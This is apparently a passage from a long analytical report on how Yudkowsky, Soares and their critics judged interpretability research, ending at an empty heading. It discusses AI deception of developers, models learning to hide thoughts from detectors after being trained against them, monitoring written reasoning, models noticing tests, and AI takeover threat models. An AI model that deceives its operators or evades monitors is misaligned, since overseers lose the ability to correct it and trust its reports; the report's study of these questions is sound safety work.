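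"We are fans of this field," Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (2025). They say that about ten years earlier, they told a major philanthropic foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could figure out how. They explain that outsiders could expand this kind of research much more easily than MIRI's own. Proven researchers from other areas could move into it if someone paid them enough, and a grantmaker could tell good work from bad. The foundation did not spend the money, but they would still recommend doing so today.

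They don't name the foundation, and this is their own recollection, but it is believable because Yudkowsky made the same argument about checkable results to Patel two years before the book came out. The argument also resolves an apparent contradiction with *AGI Ruin*, where he predicted that a billion dollars for AI safety would produce mostly noise. His complaint there was that people in the field could not recognize progress, and he thought they could in interpretability.

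Yudkowsky and Soares admire the field but are not impressed by its results. They guess that interpretability is between 1/5,000 and 1/50 of the way to where it would need to be to tackle the big problems in AI. This hundredfold range expresses their opinion more than it measures progress. They compare today's understanding of AI with what engineers knew about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit that they did not calculate this figure either.

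Soares and Yudkowsky were partly answering people who had greatly overstated how well researchers understand AI, so they naturally dwelt on how little is understood. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box, and it later repeated this to the British Parliament. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, eventually conceded that it was untrue.

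One result nevertheless delighted Yudkowsky. Language models of 2024 often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Arora and colleagues later studied. They had also trained another AI to summarize the findings in English. When the model got the comparison wrong, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

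Yudkowsky writes that he applauded hard as soon as the demonstration ended, because he had never before seen anyone find an unwanted influence inside a language model and remove it to fix a mistake. He also kept in mind that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares compare the achievement to climbing one foot up a thousand-foot mountain. Since each new generation of models is much more complex than the last, they find it hard to see interpretability catching up at its current pace, a judgment Yudkowsky had already expressed with a hand gesture in 2023.

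The Transluce result also shows that understanding a fault can lead directly to a repair, and Yudkowsky described it that way. So he cannot believe that seeing a problem inside a model never helps anyone fix it. He and Soares must be making a narrower claim, which they explain in their answer to another question.

### What to do with a dangerous thought

People in the AI industry, including a few heads of laboratories, have told Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI will not be able to deceive its makers, because they have full access to its "brain". The argument is that an AI would have to think at least once that deception would be useful before it deceived anyone, and somebody would notice. If it had too many thoughts for people to read, other AIs could read them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* (2025). They are therefore judging whether reading an AI's thoughts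 would keep everyone safe, which is a much stricter test than whether interpretability is worth doing.

Their first objection is that an AI's thoughts are hard to read, as the researchers who study them say themselves. Since late 2024, developers have been training "reasoning" models, which write out long notes before they answer. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that these notes are far more readable than a model's activations, but they call them misleading and say that an AI has many other places to hide its thoughts. They also suspect that current AIs have fairly simple thoughts, so reading them will get harder as AIs get smarter. They don't expect other AIs to solve this, because a weak AI would struggle with a task that defeats brilliant human scientists, and one smart enough to succeed would probably be dangerous itself.

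Soares spoke in similar terms in late 2025 in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He said that when ordinary software misbehaves, its programmers can usually trace the fault to something they wrote and correct it, but when an AI threatens a reporter, as Microsoft's chatbot Sydney did in 2023, its makers cannot find out exactly why. This fairly describes the usual situation, though researchers had by then traced at least one strange answer, in the 9.11 case, to a plausible cause.

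These objections are to the state of the art, and better research could overcome them. The second objection would apply even then. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what developers are supposed to do when a working alarm goes off. The developers could train the AI until the alarm stops, but that may only teach it to hide its thoughts from the alarm. Yudkowsky had given the same warning in item 27 of his list.

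The explanation of why the thoughts would come back is fuller than in 2022. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that an AI's interest in turning against people is not "a shallow aspect of temperament" that trainers can remove. They think a mature AI would have different preferences from its operators and would get more of what it prefers by subverting them. An AI that is good at noticing real advantages of every kind would probably notice this one too. To remove the thought, developers would have to make the AI worse at noticing opportunities in general or give it preferences that make subversion unattractive. The first would spoil what makes the AI useful, and nobody knows how to do the second.

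The Transluce case differs from the one they fear because the associations with dates and Bible verses were a mistake, and the model got better at its task without them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a capable AI that sees an advantage in deceiving its operators would be making no mistake. This argument depends on the premise that the AI's preferences would conflict with human ones. Someone who thinks training can produce roughly the right preferences will expect the alarm to go off rarely, and will be more hopeful about what developers can do when it does.

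Yudkowsky and Soares give a more modest example, which is that language models "hallucinate", or confidently make things up. They write that no engineer comes close to understanding exactly which mechanisms cause this, or could remove only the hallucinating parts. They expect the deceptive parts to be even harder to remove.

Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a best case in which, with extreme luck, "the heroes working on AI interpretability" build alarms that catch a fraction of an AI's deceptive thoughts. They doubt that everybody would then stop, and they fear that "profoundly thoughtless engineers" would retrain the AI until the alarms fell silent. The printed book also calls interpretability researchers heroes, in the same paragraph where it points out that seeing an AI's bad thoughts does not enable anyone to design an AI without them.

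Toward the end of their answer, they say that when they started working on alignment, it was not yet clear that AI would come out of a training process its makers don't understand. It seemed a decent bet that people would have to figure out how intelligence works to build it. They expected alignment to be difficult even if people did. Reading an AI's thoughts, they say, would take researchers only one step back toward that "slightly easier problem", because someone who can read a mind may still not understand it in detail or know how to change it. They conclude, "It's helpful, but it's not a solution."

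That is an almost explicit verdict of "insufficient," as this report uses the term. In their answer about what experts understand, Soares and Yudkowsky say that knowing what AIs are thinking would be "enormously helpful" for alignment research.

### From "not a solution" to a halt

Immediately after that verdict, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they see no feasible technological solution "accessible from where we stand today", and that humanity therefore needs to back off. This conclusion doesn't follow from the insufficiency of interpretability alone, because some other technique, or a combination of several, could still be good enough. It also depends on the claims that every other technical plan is inadequate and that it is too dangerous to find out by trying.

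They defend both claims in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, using the example of the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, answered doubts about the carbon-fiber hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, objected that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that monitoring would not be enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The *Titan* made a few more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

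Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a mature theory of such hulls, OceanGate would have known which readings were dangerous. They write that AI companies have no comparable theory of how an AI's motives will change as it gets smarter. They compare the field to alchemy in the year 1100, when half a dozen alchemists might each have offered a plan for turning lead into gold. None would have worked, so the number of plans was no reason for hope. Submarine builders learned from the vessels they lost, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers could not learn this way, because the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everybody.

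However, the *Titan*'s sensors picked up the damage almost a year before the implosion, and a company that had listened to Lochridge could have stopped diving and kept everyone alive. Stopping would have required much less theory than building a sound hull. The story therefore supports a halt more directly than it supports doubts about measurement, which is presumably how Soares and Yudkowsky intend it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that clearer warning signs in the future would be "a lot more helpful if humanity starts preparing now".

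The comparison with alchemy is also telling because alchemy eventually gave way to chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that modern experts can turn tiny amounts of lead into gold. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they call it arrogant to suppose that scientists a million years from now will understand little more about intelligence than people did in 2025. They do not think the necessary understanding is impossible in principle, and a halt would give researchers time to acquire it. Yudkowsky proposed this order when he told Patel that people should claim the prizes first and reconsider afterwards.

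### What changed after 2022

The main arguments hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky still held that interpretability was advancing too slowly, that an alarm would not show anyone how to build a safe system, and that training against the alarm would teach an AI to evade it. His language became much warmer, and three years after his line about dying with more dignity, he was calling the researchers heroes. But MIRI kept that line when it revised *AGI Ruin* four months before the book came out, and Yudkowsky had already singled out Olah for praise in 2021. The most likely explanation for the difference in tone is that he wrote *AGI Ruin* for people on LessWrong who knew his views, and the book for members of the public who did not.

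Some of what Yudkowsky and Soares said was new, or at least new in public. Both men warned in 2023 that understanding AI systems might speed up capabilities research, a risk that none of the nine items on interpretability in *AGI Ruin* mentions. They do not seem to have given it much weight afterwards. Their two main discussions of interpretability on the book's website don't mention it, and there they recommend spending a billion dollars without requiring secrecy. *AGI Ruin* doesn't include that recommendation either, though by their account they were already making it before the list was published.

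The most important change was in what they wanted people to do. On Bankless in February 2023, Yudkowsky said that if there was any hope, it probably lay in a technical solution, and that anyone hoping for a political one had not understood the problem. About five weeks later, *Time* published his call for a moratorium. He told Patel that he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. By 2025, both he and Soares were mainly calling for a halt. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on LessWrong, reports that MIRI and others have suggested "an immediate and decisive halt" to advancing general AI.

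By Soares and Yudkowsky's own reasoning, this change makes detection more valuable. In 2022, Yudkowsky expected that if one company heeded an alarm, another would destroy the world two years later. If governments could stop every company at once, an alarm that persuaded them to do so could prevent the disaster, even if nobody knew how to repair the AI that set it off.

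## Pessimists who judged interpretability more harshly

Some writers who feared an AI catastrophe came close to calling interpretability worthless, impossible or harmful. None claimed to speak for MIRI, and one defended the kind of impossibility argument that Yudkowsky had disowned. But most of their posts appeared in late 2022 and 2023, on forums where people were also discussing *AGI Ruin*, so readers could easily have attributed their conclusions to MIRI.

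### Better done without it

The most thorough of these attacks is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety. A "theory of impact" explains how a piece of research would reduce the danger from AI, and Neel Nanda had listed 20 for interpretability. Segerie rejected most of them and concluded that whatever people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He also warned readers that he had erred toward claims that were too strong, because he wanted to start arguments about specific points.

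Segerie was most confident about deception, which he took to be the field's main motivation. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offered any way to deal with a deceptive model, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He also repeated Hubinger's point that there may be no deceptive thought to find. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan to do so, but still seize it when the chance comes.

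Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Segerie called this strategy "doomed from the start", because a feature is not dangerous by itself. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the network may simply be good at recognizing guns. A model's awareness of its own situation may also consist of harmless pieces, such as knowing the date and what its users need. Removing those pieces would make the model worse at its job.

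In support, Segerie cited three items from *AGI Ruin*, including the warning about training against a detector, though he said he did not fully agree with all of them. He reached a different conclusion from Yudkowsky, who had warned in the same list against trusting visible behavior. Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would probably have done so by prompting the model and reading its answers.

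Segerie wanted researchers to shift their effort from interpretability to other work. He expected that the first AIs as capable as people would have to reason in words to plan anything as elaborate as a takeover. He thought monitoring those words would be much easier than monitoring activations, provided that developers and regulators kept AI reasoning in words. He also recommended tests for dangerous capabilities, alarming demonstrations and technical work that regulators could use. As evidence that the field was out of balance, he cited training programs, including an advanced course whose participants had chosen interpretability for 14 of their 16 final projects in June 2023.

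The organizer of that course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, and that the organizer's own alternative to interpretability had been a career in finance, not other safety research. This matters because Segerie mainly objects that interpretability draws people and effort away from other safety research, and someone who would otherwise have gone into finance takes nothing away from it.

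The "almost" in his title covers several exceptions. He thought interpretability was an excellent way to get people interested in AI safety and could help testers find strange failures. He saw promise in locating a system's goal inside the network and replacing it with a better one. He was "kind of excited" about training that disturbs a model's activations and teaches it to behave well anyway, so that it stays safe even in internal states that no known prompt produces. He also called interpretability research "still commendable" and wrote that some people should probably be doing it, so his considered view was not that it is worthless.

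### What other researchers replied

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought Segerie was asking for the wrong kind of justification. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. He considered interpretability the "clear best bet" for understanding how neural networks learn and thought that was reason enough to do it, though he agreed that too many newcomers were choosing it. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research. Ngo replied that scientists should look for deep problems where they can get quick feedback from reality, and that interpretability was one. Yudkowsky had given Patel a similar reason for offering prizes in the field.

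Hubinger pointed out that Segerie had quoted his doubts about catching deception with interpretability but left out his opinion that the other methods are even harder. Segerie preferred to monitor a model's written reasoning, but this has the same weakness as monitoring its activations. A model does not have to mention its deception in its reasoning, and training it not to mention it carries the same risk as training against any other detector. This is a serious objection to the part of the post Segerie was surest of, because even if interpretability cannot yet catch a deceptive model, that is no reason to give it up unless another method can do better.

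Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, pointed out that Segerie's main objections were not specific to interpretability. Any technique for building aligned AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and training an AI against any test risks teaching it to fool the test. Shah suggested that Segerie should have called his post "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment research mattered less than persuading governments and companies to coordinate, and said he had picked interpretability as a narrow target to practice his writing on. His low opinion of interpretability therefore largely reflected his view of technical work in general. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had also put coordination first, but they still wanted more money spent on interpretability.

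Ryan Greenblatt partly agreed with Segerie. He distinguished mechanistic interpretability, which works upward from neurons and their connections, from methods that directly examine what a model is doing as a whole. He thought the first would be useful only if it achieved very ambitious goals. He estimated that an adequate explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would fill at least 200,000 pages. Researchers in 2023 were very far from that. Even when they picked parts of a model that were easy to explain, their explanations typically captured less than a much smaller model could do. He saw a clearer use for the second approach. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought much of Segerie's case amounted to saying that existing work was unimpressive. "We can just do better work," he wrote, though he also wished that everyone considering the field would read Segerie's post first.

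Segerie reviewed his own claims around the turn of 2025. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. But he was surprised by how well sparse autoencoders had worked, and he admitted that he had been too dismissive of the value of understanding models for its own sake. Nanda, a leader of the field whose list Segerie had attacked, moved somewhat closer to Segerie's view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), where he called interpretability "insufficient" and gave reasons for not relying on it. He also saw obvious problems with behavioral tests, since models can already detect when they are being tested.

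### Arguments from impossibility

Peter S. Park, a researcher with a background in biology and social science, argued in 2022 that the upside of interpretability was limited. In some complex systems, no calculation can predict what will happen faster than letting the system run, and he expected this to be true of an advanced AI acting in the world. Even complete knowledge of the AI's insides would not be enough to predict its behavior, which would also depend on surroundings that nobody had tested. He drew an analogy to biology, where scientists learned almost entirely from watching animals that evolution had given them a desire for sex rather than for offspring, and still know little about which genes produce that desire. Park quoted Yudkowsky's praise of Olah's work and suggested that it might be mistaken. When readers objected, he explained that he did expect useful results, but slowly.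 His main objection was therefore that interpretability was too slow, and he also worried that an AI could exploit a line of research that taught people little about the AI. He thought that people "could very well die" if they tried to build an aligned AGI, though he put the probability below 100 percent. He thought the best strategy by far was not to build one.

Remmelt Ellen went much further in messages that he sent to a friend in November 2022 and later posted as *Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety*. He drew on Forrest Landry, whom he describes as a polymath and former Pentagon engineer. Ellen argues that an AI's effects on the world determine whether people survive. These effects depend on everything the AI's outputs encounter, including people's reactions, and they return to the AI as new inputs. Someone who inspects the network sees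 only a small part of this process. Ellen also argues that the parts of a network don't each have one fixed meaning, and he compares them to the liver. Pupils learn that the liver filters toxins from the blood, students discover that it does much more, and specialists eventually realize that they cannot list everything it does in every circumstance.

Ellen and Landry's argument depends on what they call substrate-needs convergence. An AI that maintains and extends itself consists of many changing parts. Some parts will happen to affect the world in ways that keep them running and get more of them built, so they will become more common, much as in natural selection. Ellen and Landry think that the conditions such hardware needs are deadly to living things, so the process eventually kills everyone, whatever aims the builders gave the AI. No part contains a record of why it survived, so inspecting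 the parts would not reveal the reason. Landry believes that alignment requires a way to correct an AI's errors, which in turn requires interpretability, but that interpretability cannot stop the convergence. He concludes that safe AGI is impossible.

Of the writers in this group, Ellen came closest to calling interpretability worthless. When a friend asked whether it would at least be helpful, Ellen answered that it would help with narrow AI, meaning systems with a limited range of tasks, but that for AGI it would give engineers false confidence and companies a marketing tool. He called current efforts "net really unhelpful" and acknowledged that he was in effect telling colleagues that their work was "useless for AGI safety".

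One reader objected that the same reasoning would rule out antibiotics, because many infections are not bacterial. Another pointed out that many of Ellen's arguments apply to any computer program with inputs and outputs, yet people clearly can understand some programs well enough for it to be useful. Ellen allowed that interpretability might detect an AI that intends to kill everyone, but called this one of the most straightforward threats one could want to detect. If interpretability can do this, the word "cannot" in his title is too strong, because detecting such an AI contributes to safety even if the same tool is no use against a slower danger that comes later.

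Yudkowsky did not think aligned AI was impossible in principle, so he cannot have agreed with Ellen and Landry. When Ellen repeated his own argument under Segerie's post, a reader replied that Ellen was more pessimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky.

### Arguments that it does net harm

Segerie headed his discussion of harm "Interpretability May Be Overall Harmful". He repeated Soares's warning about publishing discoveries and also worried about false confidence. After five hours studying one mechanism in a language model, he had felt that he understood far more than he did. He also suspected AI companies of using safety research to make their work on capabilities look legitimate. Perhaps his main problem with the field was that it encouraged people to think they must build dangerous AIs first and align them afterwards. Ngo strongly disagreed, because he thought people could make AI safe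 by design only if they understood what happens inside it.

Connor Leahy's *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023) was less tentative than Segerie's post. Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, expected most mechanistic interpretability to make AI more powerful rather than improve oversight, because institutions had no incentive to give up capability gains or submit to monitoring. He called the work of Olah's team "brilliant" but at a very early stage, and believed that for now it did more to make companies like Anthropic look safe than to reduce the danger.

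In 2023, Nicholas Kross proposed as a rule of thumb that interpretability research is dangerous if it shows an AI's thoughts more clearly without giving people a reliable way to change them, and less dangerous if it helps people steer the AI. He considered interpretability essential for steering, but predicted that the chance of disaster would rise if people who cared about alignment kept going into the field. By his rule, detecting a problem without being able to fix it makes matters worse, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares call detection helpful even though they also doubt that it leads to a fix.

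Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, asked how researchers could ensure that the safety benefits outweigh the risks. They thought it much safer to find out what an AI values than how it plans, since developers could use knowledge of its planning to improve the AI. They especially feared tools that would let an AI understand and improve itself. But they warned that if cautious researchers left the field, commercial ones might do the same work more recklessly.

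Their evidence that interpretability had already sped up capabilities research was thin. They cited DeepMind's discovery of a better balance between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from, but DeepMind found this by training many models and comparing their performance, not by looking inside them. Their better example was a report by Marius Hobbhahn and a coauthor that two capabilities papers were motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Both research teams had confirmed this. These may be the same two papers that a reader of Soares's post had in mind, so the 2023 debate may have rested on very few cases.

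The argument reappeared in *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* (2025), by a software engineer and self-described "concerned layman" who did not work in machine learning. The engineer expected a mature science of neural networks to suggest better algorithms, and more reliable products to earn AI companies more money. Several people in the field had said that interpretability would not improve algorithms in this way, and the engineer was unsure whether they were right. The post also argued that a lie detector can show that a model knows it is lying only if the model keeps track of what is true, which an equally capable model might not do. The engineer still called the field "very promising" and thought it could supply useful tools if somebody solved alignment or governments agreed to a pause.

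By then Segerie had withdrawn much of his own claim, though not his warning about false confidence. In his review he wrote that he had probably been wrong about the danger of interpretability advancing capabilities, because it had not yet boosted them significantly and even useful sparse autoencoders probably would not. He added that he would not be very surprised if interpretability one day led to a far more efficient way of training AI.

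The table gives each author's harshest judgment and leaves out exceptions and later changes of mind.

| Author | Date | Judgment | Words that support it | General outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 2022 | Too slow | "not fast enough to solve alignment in a short amount of time" | Pessimistic, but gave no exact odds |
| Ellen, drawing on Landry | November 2022 | Impossible in principle | "does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety" | Thought AGI would eventually kill everyone |
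| Kross | 2023 | Harmful on balance | "the probability of AGI ruin will tend to increase" | Unclear; worried, but gave no odds |
| Mckernon and Shovelain | 2023 | Harmful on balance, in some cases | "can increase the existential risk posed by AI" | Unclear; called powerful AI an existential threat |
| Segerie | August 2023 | Harmful on balance, as a possibility | "Interpretability May Be Overall Harmful" | Unclear; wanted to wait "a couple of decades" before reconsidering AGI |
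| Leahy | August 2023 | Harmful on balance | "by default it will likely be net dangerous" | Worried, but gave no odds in this post |
| "Concerned layman" | 2025 | Harmful on balance | "Mech Interp will accelerate capabilities faster than safety" | Unclear; feared loss of control |

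## How critics and commentators summarized these views

Richard Ngo gave the bluntest summary of Yudkowsky's opinion while defending interpretability in the comments on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 post. Ngo had called the research the clear best bet for understanding how neural networks learn. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, answered that Ngo was not addressing the post's argument, because most of the leading work did not seem likely to make AI safer any time soon. Ngo replied that people in the debate have very different standards for what counts as useful, and gave the example that "to Eliezer, none of this is useful". Some copies of the discussion omit the name beside this reply, but it continues Ngo's objection in the thread he started, and Casper answers as if to Ngo.

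Ngo's remark is wrong if taken literally. Six months before Segerie's post, Yudkowsky had described Olah's work as unabashedly good, and in March 2023 he had proposed up to $100 billion in prizes for interpretability. But Ngo was illustrating how much people's standards differ, and his other example was that many machine-learning researchers consider nearly all arguments about long-term benefits too speculative to discuss in depth. If research is useful only when it will probably prevent a catastrophe, then Yudkowsky did think interpretability was not useful, along with almost everything else. Ngo may also have meant more than interpretability by "none of this", since he and Casper were discussing other research directions. Someone who reads only that sentence will conclude that Yudkowsky thought the field worthless.

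### The dispute over "no idea"

A longer argument in 2023 concerned a phrase Yudkowsky did use. A commenter called ShardPhoenix objected to his "repeated claim that we have literally no idea" what goes on inside AI systems. ShardPhoenix called the claim untrue and thought Yudkowsky must know this, because researchers had published partial analyses of neural networks and had learned to control some of them in fine detail. ShardPhoenix wrote that repeating the claim without qualification cast doubt on Yudkowsky's ability or willingness to learn from new evidence.

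One person replied that "no idea" was reasonable, because people have probably never built another technology they understand so little. The person did not think Yudkowsky was accusing interpretability researchers of wasting their time, because "the not knowing is why interpretability research is necessary in the first place".

Two other people, a critic and a defender of Yudkowsky, then did most of the arguing. The critic agreed that researchers knew much less than they would like, but insisted that they knew something. The critic concluded that Yudkowsky was overconfident and could not learn from evidence against his forecast of doom. The defender replied that someone can reasonably stay pessimistic after seeing findings about today's weak systems if they doubt those findings will apply to much stronger ones. To call that person irrational, the defender argued, the critic would first have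 to show that the findings do apply.

The critic replied that it was false to say "no idea", whatever one expected of future systems. In the critic's view, a person could honestly say that interpretability had not progressed enough, but not that it "didn't progress at all" or that people knew nothing about the insides of AI.

The defender pointed out that these last two claims are different and that Yudkowsky had made only the one about knowledge. He had "repeatedly and publicly praised" the work of Olah and of Distill, an online journal that published much of it. The defender said ShardPhoenix and the critic had imposed their own reading on Yudkowsky when they took him to mean that no interpretability work had been done. As a test of what people knew, the defender asked whether anyone could write by hand the algorithms that a large language model has learned, and said that nobody could.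 The defender also argued that people who say we have no idea how the brain works do not mean that neuroscience does not exist. The defender thought the published results were very cool, but wanted to judge them by whether people could learn from them what a large model was really doing.

The critic thought this test was far too strict, because someone can know a great deal about the video game Borderlands 3, and even alter its saved games, without being able to program it. Checking how something works is usually easier than making it. The critic accused Yudkowsky and the defender of treating knowledge as either complete or absent, when it is nearly always partial.

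Another reader expected that Yudkowsky would be more nuanced in a private conversation, and thought he mainly wanted to know whether interpretability had progressed enough to avert disaster. This reader thought he was right to keep the message simple, even if it lost some nuance, because he rarely got to address a wide audience. Another compared his attitude to halting work on transistors until somebody understood exactly how they worked. Someone objected that engineers had a good idea of how transistors worked, and someone else answered that it took them about five years to understand one of the central processes. Another participant said that if Yudkowsky thought existing interpretability work was unhelpful he should say so, but "he shouldn't speak as though it doesn't exist".

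The critic was right that "no idea" was false if taken literally, because researchers did know something about what goes on inside a network. By 2023, researchers had studied a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it kept an internal record of the board position. When they altered that record, the network's choice of moves changed accordingly.

But that network was small and played only one game, and the best explanations of language models were much less complete. Segerie described an analysis of how GPT-2 small, a tiny model by the standards of 2023, continues a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". He estimated that a full explanation of the mechanism would take a three-hour video, and it still would not cover why those two names were the candidates. Researchers studying an even simpler model, with two layers, revised their explanation four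 times before it accounted for 86 percent of the model's performance on the task they were studying. The defender had put the claim more carefully than Yudkowsky did, writing that people have "approximately zero idea how large neural nets do what they do". That was an exaggeration for the large models of 2023, but not an outrageous one.

The defender was also right that Yudkowsky had not denied that the research existed or had value. His claim was about what people knew, and he could make it while thinking that they should try much harder to find out.

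The two never agreed on how much a person has to know for that knowledge to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares later adopted a standard much like the defender's when they compared today's understanding of AI with what Deep Blue's engineers knew about their chess program. That standard suits predicting everything a system will do, but it is too strict for catching one particular lie, since a player can spot a cheat in Borderlands 3 without being able to write the game.

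### Perfection or nothing

Elsewhere under Segerie's post, readers argued about whether the pessimists would accept anything short of a perfect solution. Ngo had complained that "perfect is often the enemy of the good". Someone replied that for people who expect runaway self-improvement in AI, "There is only perfect, or extinction", but admitted that this might be a bit extreme. A commenter called Noosphere89 then attributed the same attitude to Soares and Yudkowsky, and said that OpenAI, unlike them, had understood that "Alignment approaches don't need to be perfect to work".

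Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had disclaimed perfection in preliminary point −2 of *AGI Ruin*. Abram Demski agreed, writing that the list "clearly flags that the problem is not achieving perfection" but achieving any significant chance of safety. Noosphere89 replied that if people did not need perfection, alignment should be really easy. Demski thought that this did not follow, and Noosphere89 eventually admitted overstating the point. The statement about Yudkowsky's standards had been a mistake, but by then the two were arguing about how hard alignment is, on which they really disagreed.

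Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) gave a similar summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published by their AI company, Mechanize. They accused Yudkowsky and Soares of arguing more like theologians than scientists. They wrote that, according to the book, "there's no room for partial solutions, or muddling through", and developers will either align superintelligence or face total extinction.

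This fairly describes what Yudkowsky and Soares expect once a superintelligence exists. They think people will get only one try, and that a half-working method will fail at that point. But it does not accurately convey what they think is worth doing before then. They said that being able to read an AI's thoughts would be helpful, though not a solution, and they wanted a billion dollars spent on the attempt. A reader who knew them only through the essay could easily infer that they see no value in a tool that solves part of the problem. Barnett and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, because they did not discuss interpretability.

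The omission also matters because interpretability, if it were good enough, could supply the specific evidence that the essay demands. The essay quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that an AI's friendly words are weak evidence about its "internal state", because its makers trained it to say such things. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Colleagues cannot look inside the coworker's head, but researchers can record everything that happens inside a model, and with good enough interpretability they could use those records to test for hidden motives. Yudkowsky and Soares have been asking people to fund this research, which is hard to square with the charge that they want to shield their theory from tests.

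### Critics who went through the arguments one by one

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, responded to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He disputed Yudkowsky's claims in the order they came up and did not summarize Yudkowsky's opinion of interpretability research. He did quote Yudkowsky asking whether anyone could build a safe AI out of "giant inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers that nobody understands at all" and adding, "maybe we need different methodology".

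Pope took this to mean that people need "an entirely new paradigm to even begin" to deal with an AI that ends up wanting something its makers did not intend. He left out the "maybe", though he introduced his reading with "from what I can tell". His summary is reasonable, since Soares wrote soon afterwards that he wanted more people to work on alternatives to the current way of building AI.

Pope argued that people can often explain where a preference comes from without looking inside the matrices, by asking what the learner was rewarded for. People like ice cream, for example, because their brains reward them for eating sugar, fat and salt. He concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he did not claim this was easy. If he is right, developers need interpretability less than Yudkowsky thinks.

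Elsewhere in the post, Pope listed several surprising facts about networks. For example, researchers can swap neighboring layers with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks, add together the changes in the weights, and get a model that is good at several of the tasks. So "nobody understands at all" was too strong a description of networks in general, although none of these facts reveals what a particular model is thinking.

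In April 2026 a LessWrong user called lc published *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which goes through Yudkowsky's list item by item. lc, who is not an alignment researcher, agreed with most of the list but formed a distinctly negative impression of Yudkowsky's perspective. On item 25, about what goes on inside a network, lc wrote that people now had "a little bit more idea". lc agreed with item 27, about training against a detector, but thought that the heads of the leading laboratories understood the danger. lc also gave a check mark to item 26, which says that seeing a harmful plan does not let anyone build a system without one, and added "(but it can certainly help!)".

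Yudkowsky and Soares had already written nearly the same thing about reading an AI's thoughts seven months before that parenthesis, which reads as a correction. They wrote it in the online supplement to their book. In 2022 Yudkowsky had also written that a warning from interpretability tools would improve humanity's odds of survival. lc could not have learned of either statement from the list itself.

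In the same review, lc described Yudkowsky as "maximally pessimistic about all possible technical approaches". This is nearly right about how likely he thinks the approaches are to succeed, since he and Soares said in 2025 that they saw no feasible technical solution within reach. But "all possible" goes too far, because Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with enough time and knowledge. The description also omits his view that interpretability was worth pursuing even though it would probably fail.

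One reader of the review quoted the phrase and thought it described a problem for MIRI. The reader argued that MIRI needs to do well in technical debates, because governments are more likely to agree to a halt if technical experts prefer one to simply doing their best with alignment. If so, MIRI should also worry that its leaders have a reputation for despising technical work, since an interpretability researcher who believes the reputation is deserved has less reason to listen to them about anything else.

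A reader who defended Yudkowsky made a version of the same mistake. This reader agreed with lc that interpretability probes and similar measures could let people safely train somewhat stronger systems, but expected a smarter AI to get around them eventually. The reader wrote that the work is "still valuable to research" for someone who thinks a slight edge might be enough to win, and added that Yudkowsky does not appear to think so. On this account, the research has value only if it might be decisive. But Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds so that people who expect to lose could still value a slight edge.

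Another commenter under the review came closer to Yudkowsky's position than either of these summaries, writing that "we don't know what's in there right now" and that nobody has a reliable way to steer what goes in. Someone else recognized these claims as items 25 and 17 of the list and agreed with both. The phrase "right now" implies that research could overturn the first claim.

### Who does dismiss interpretability

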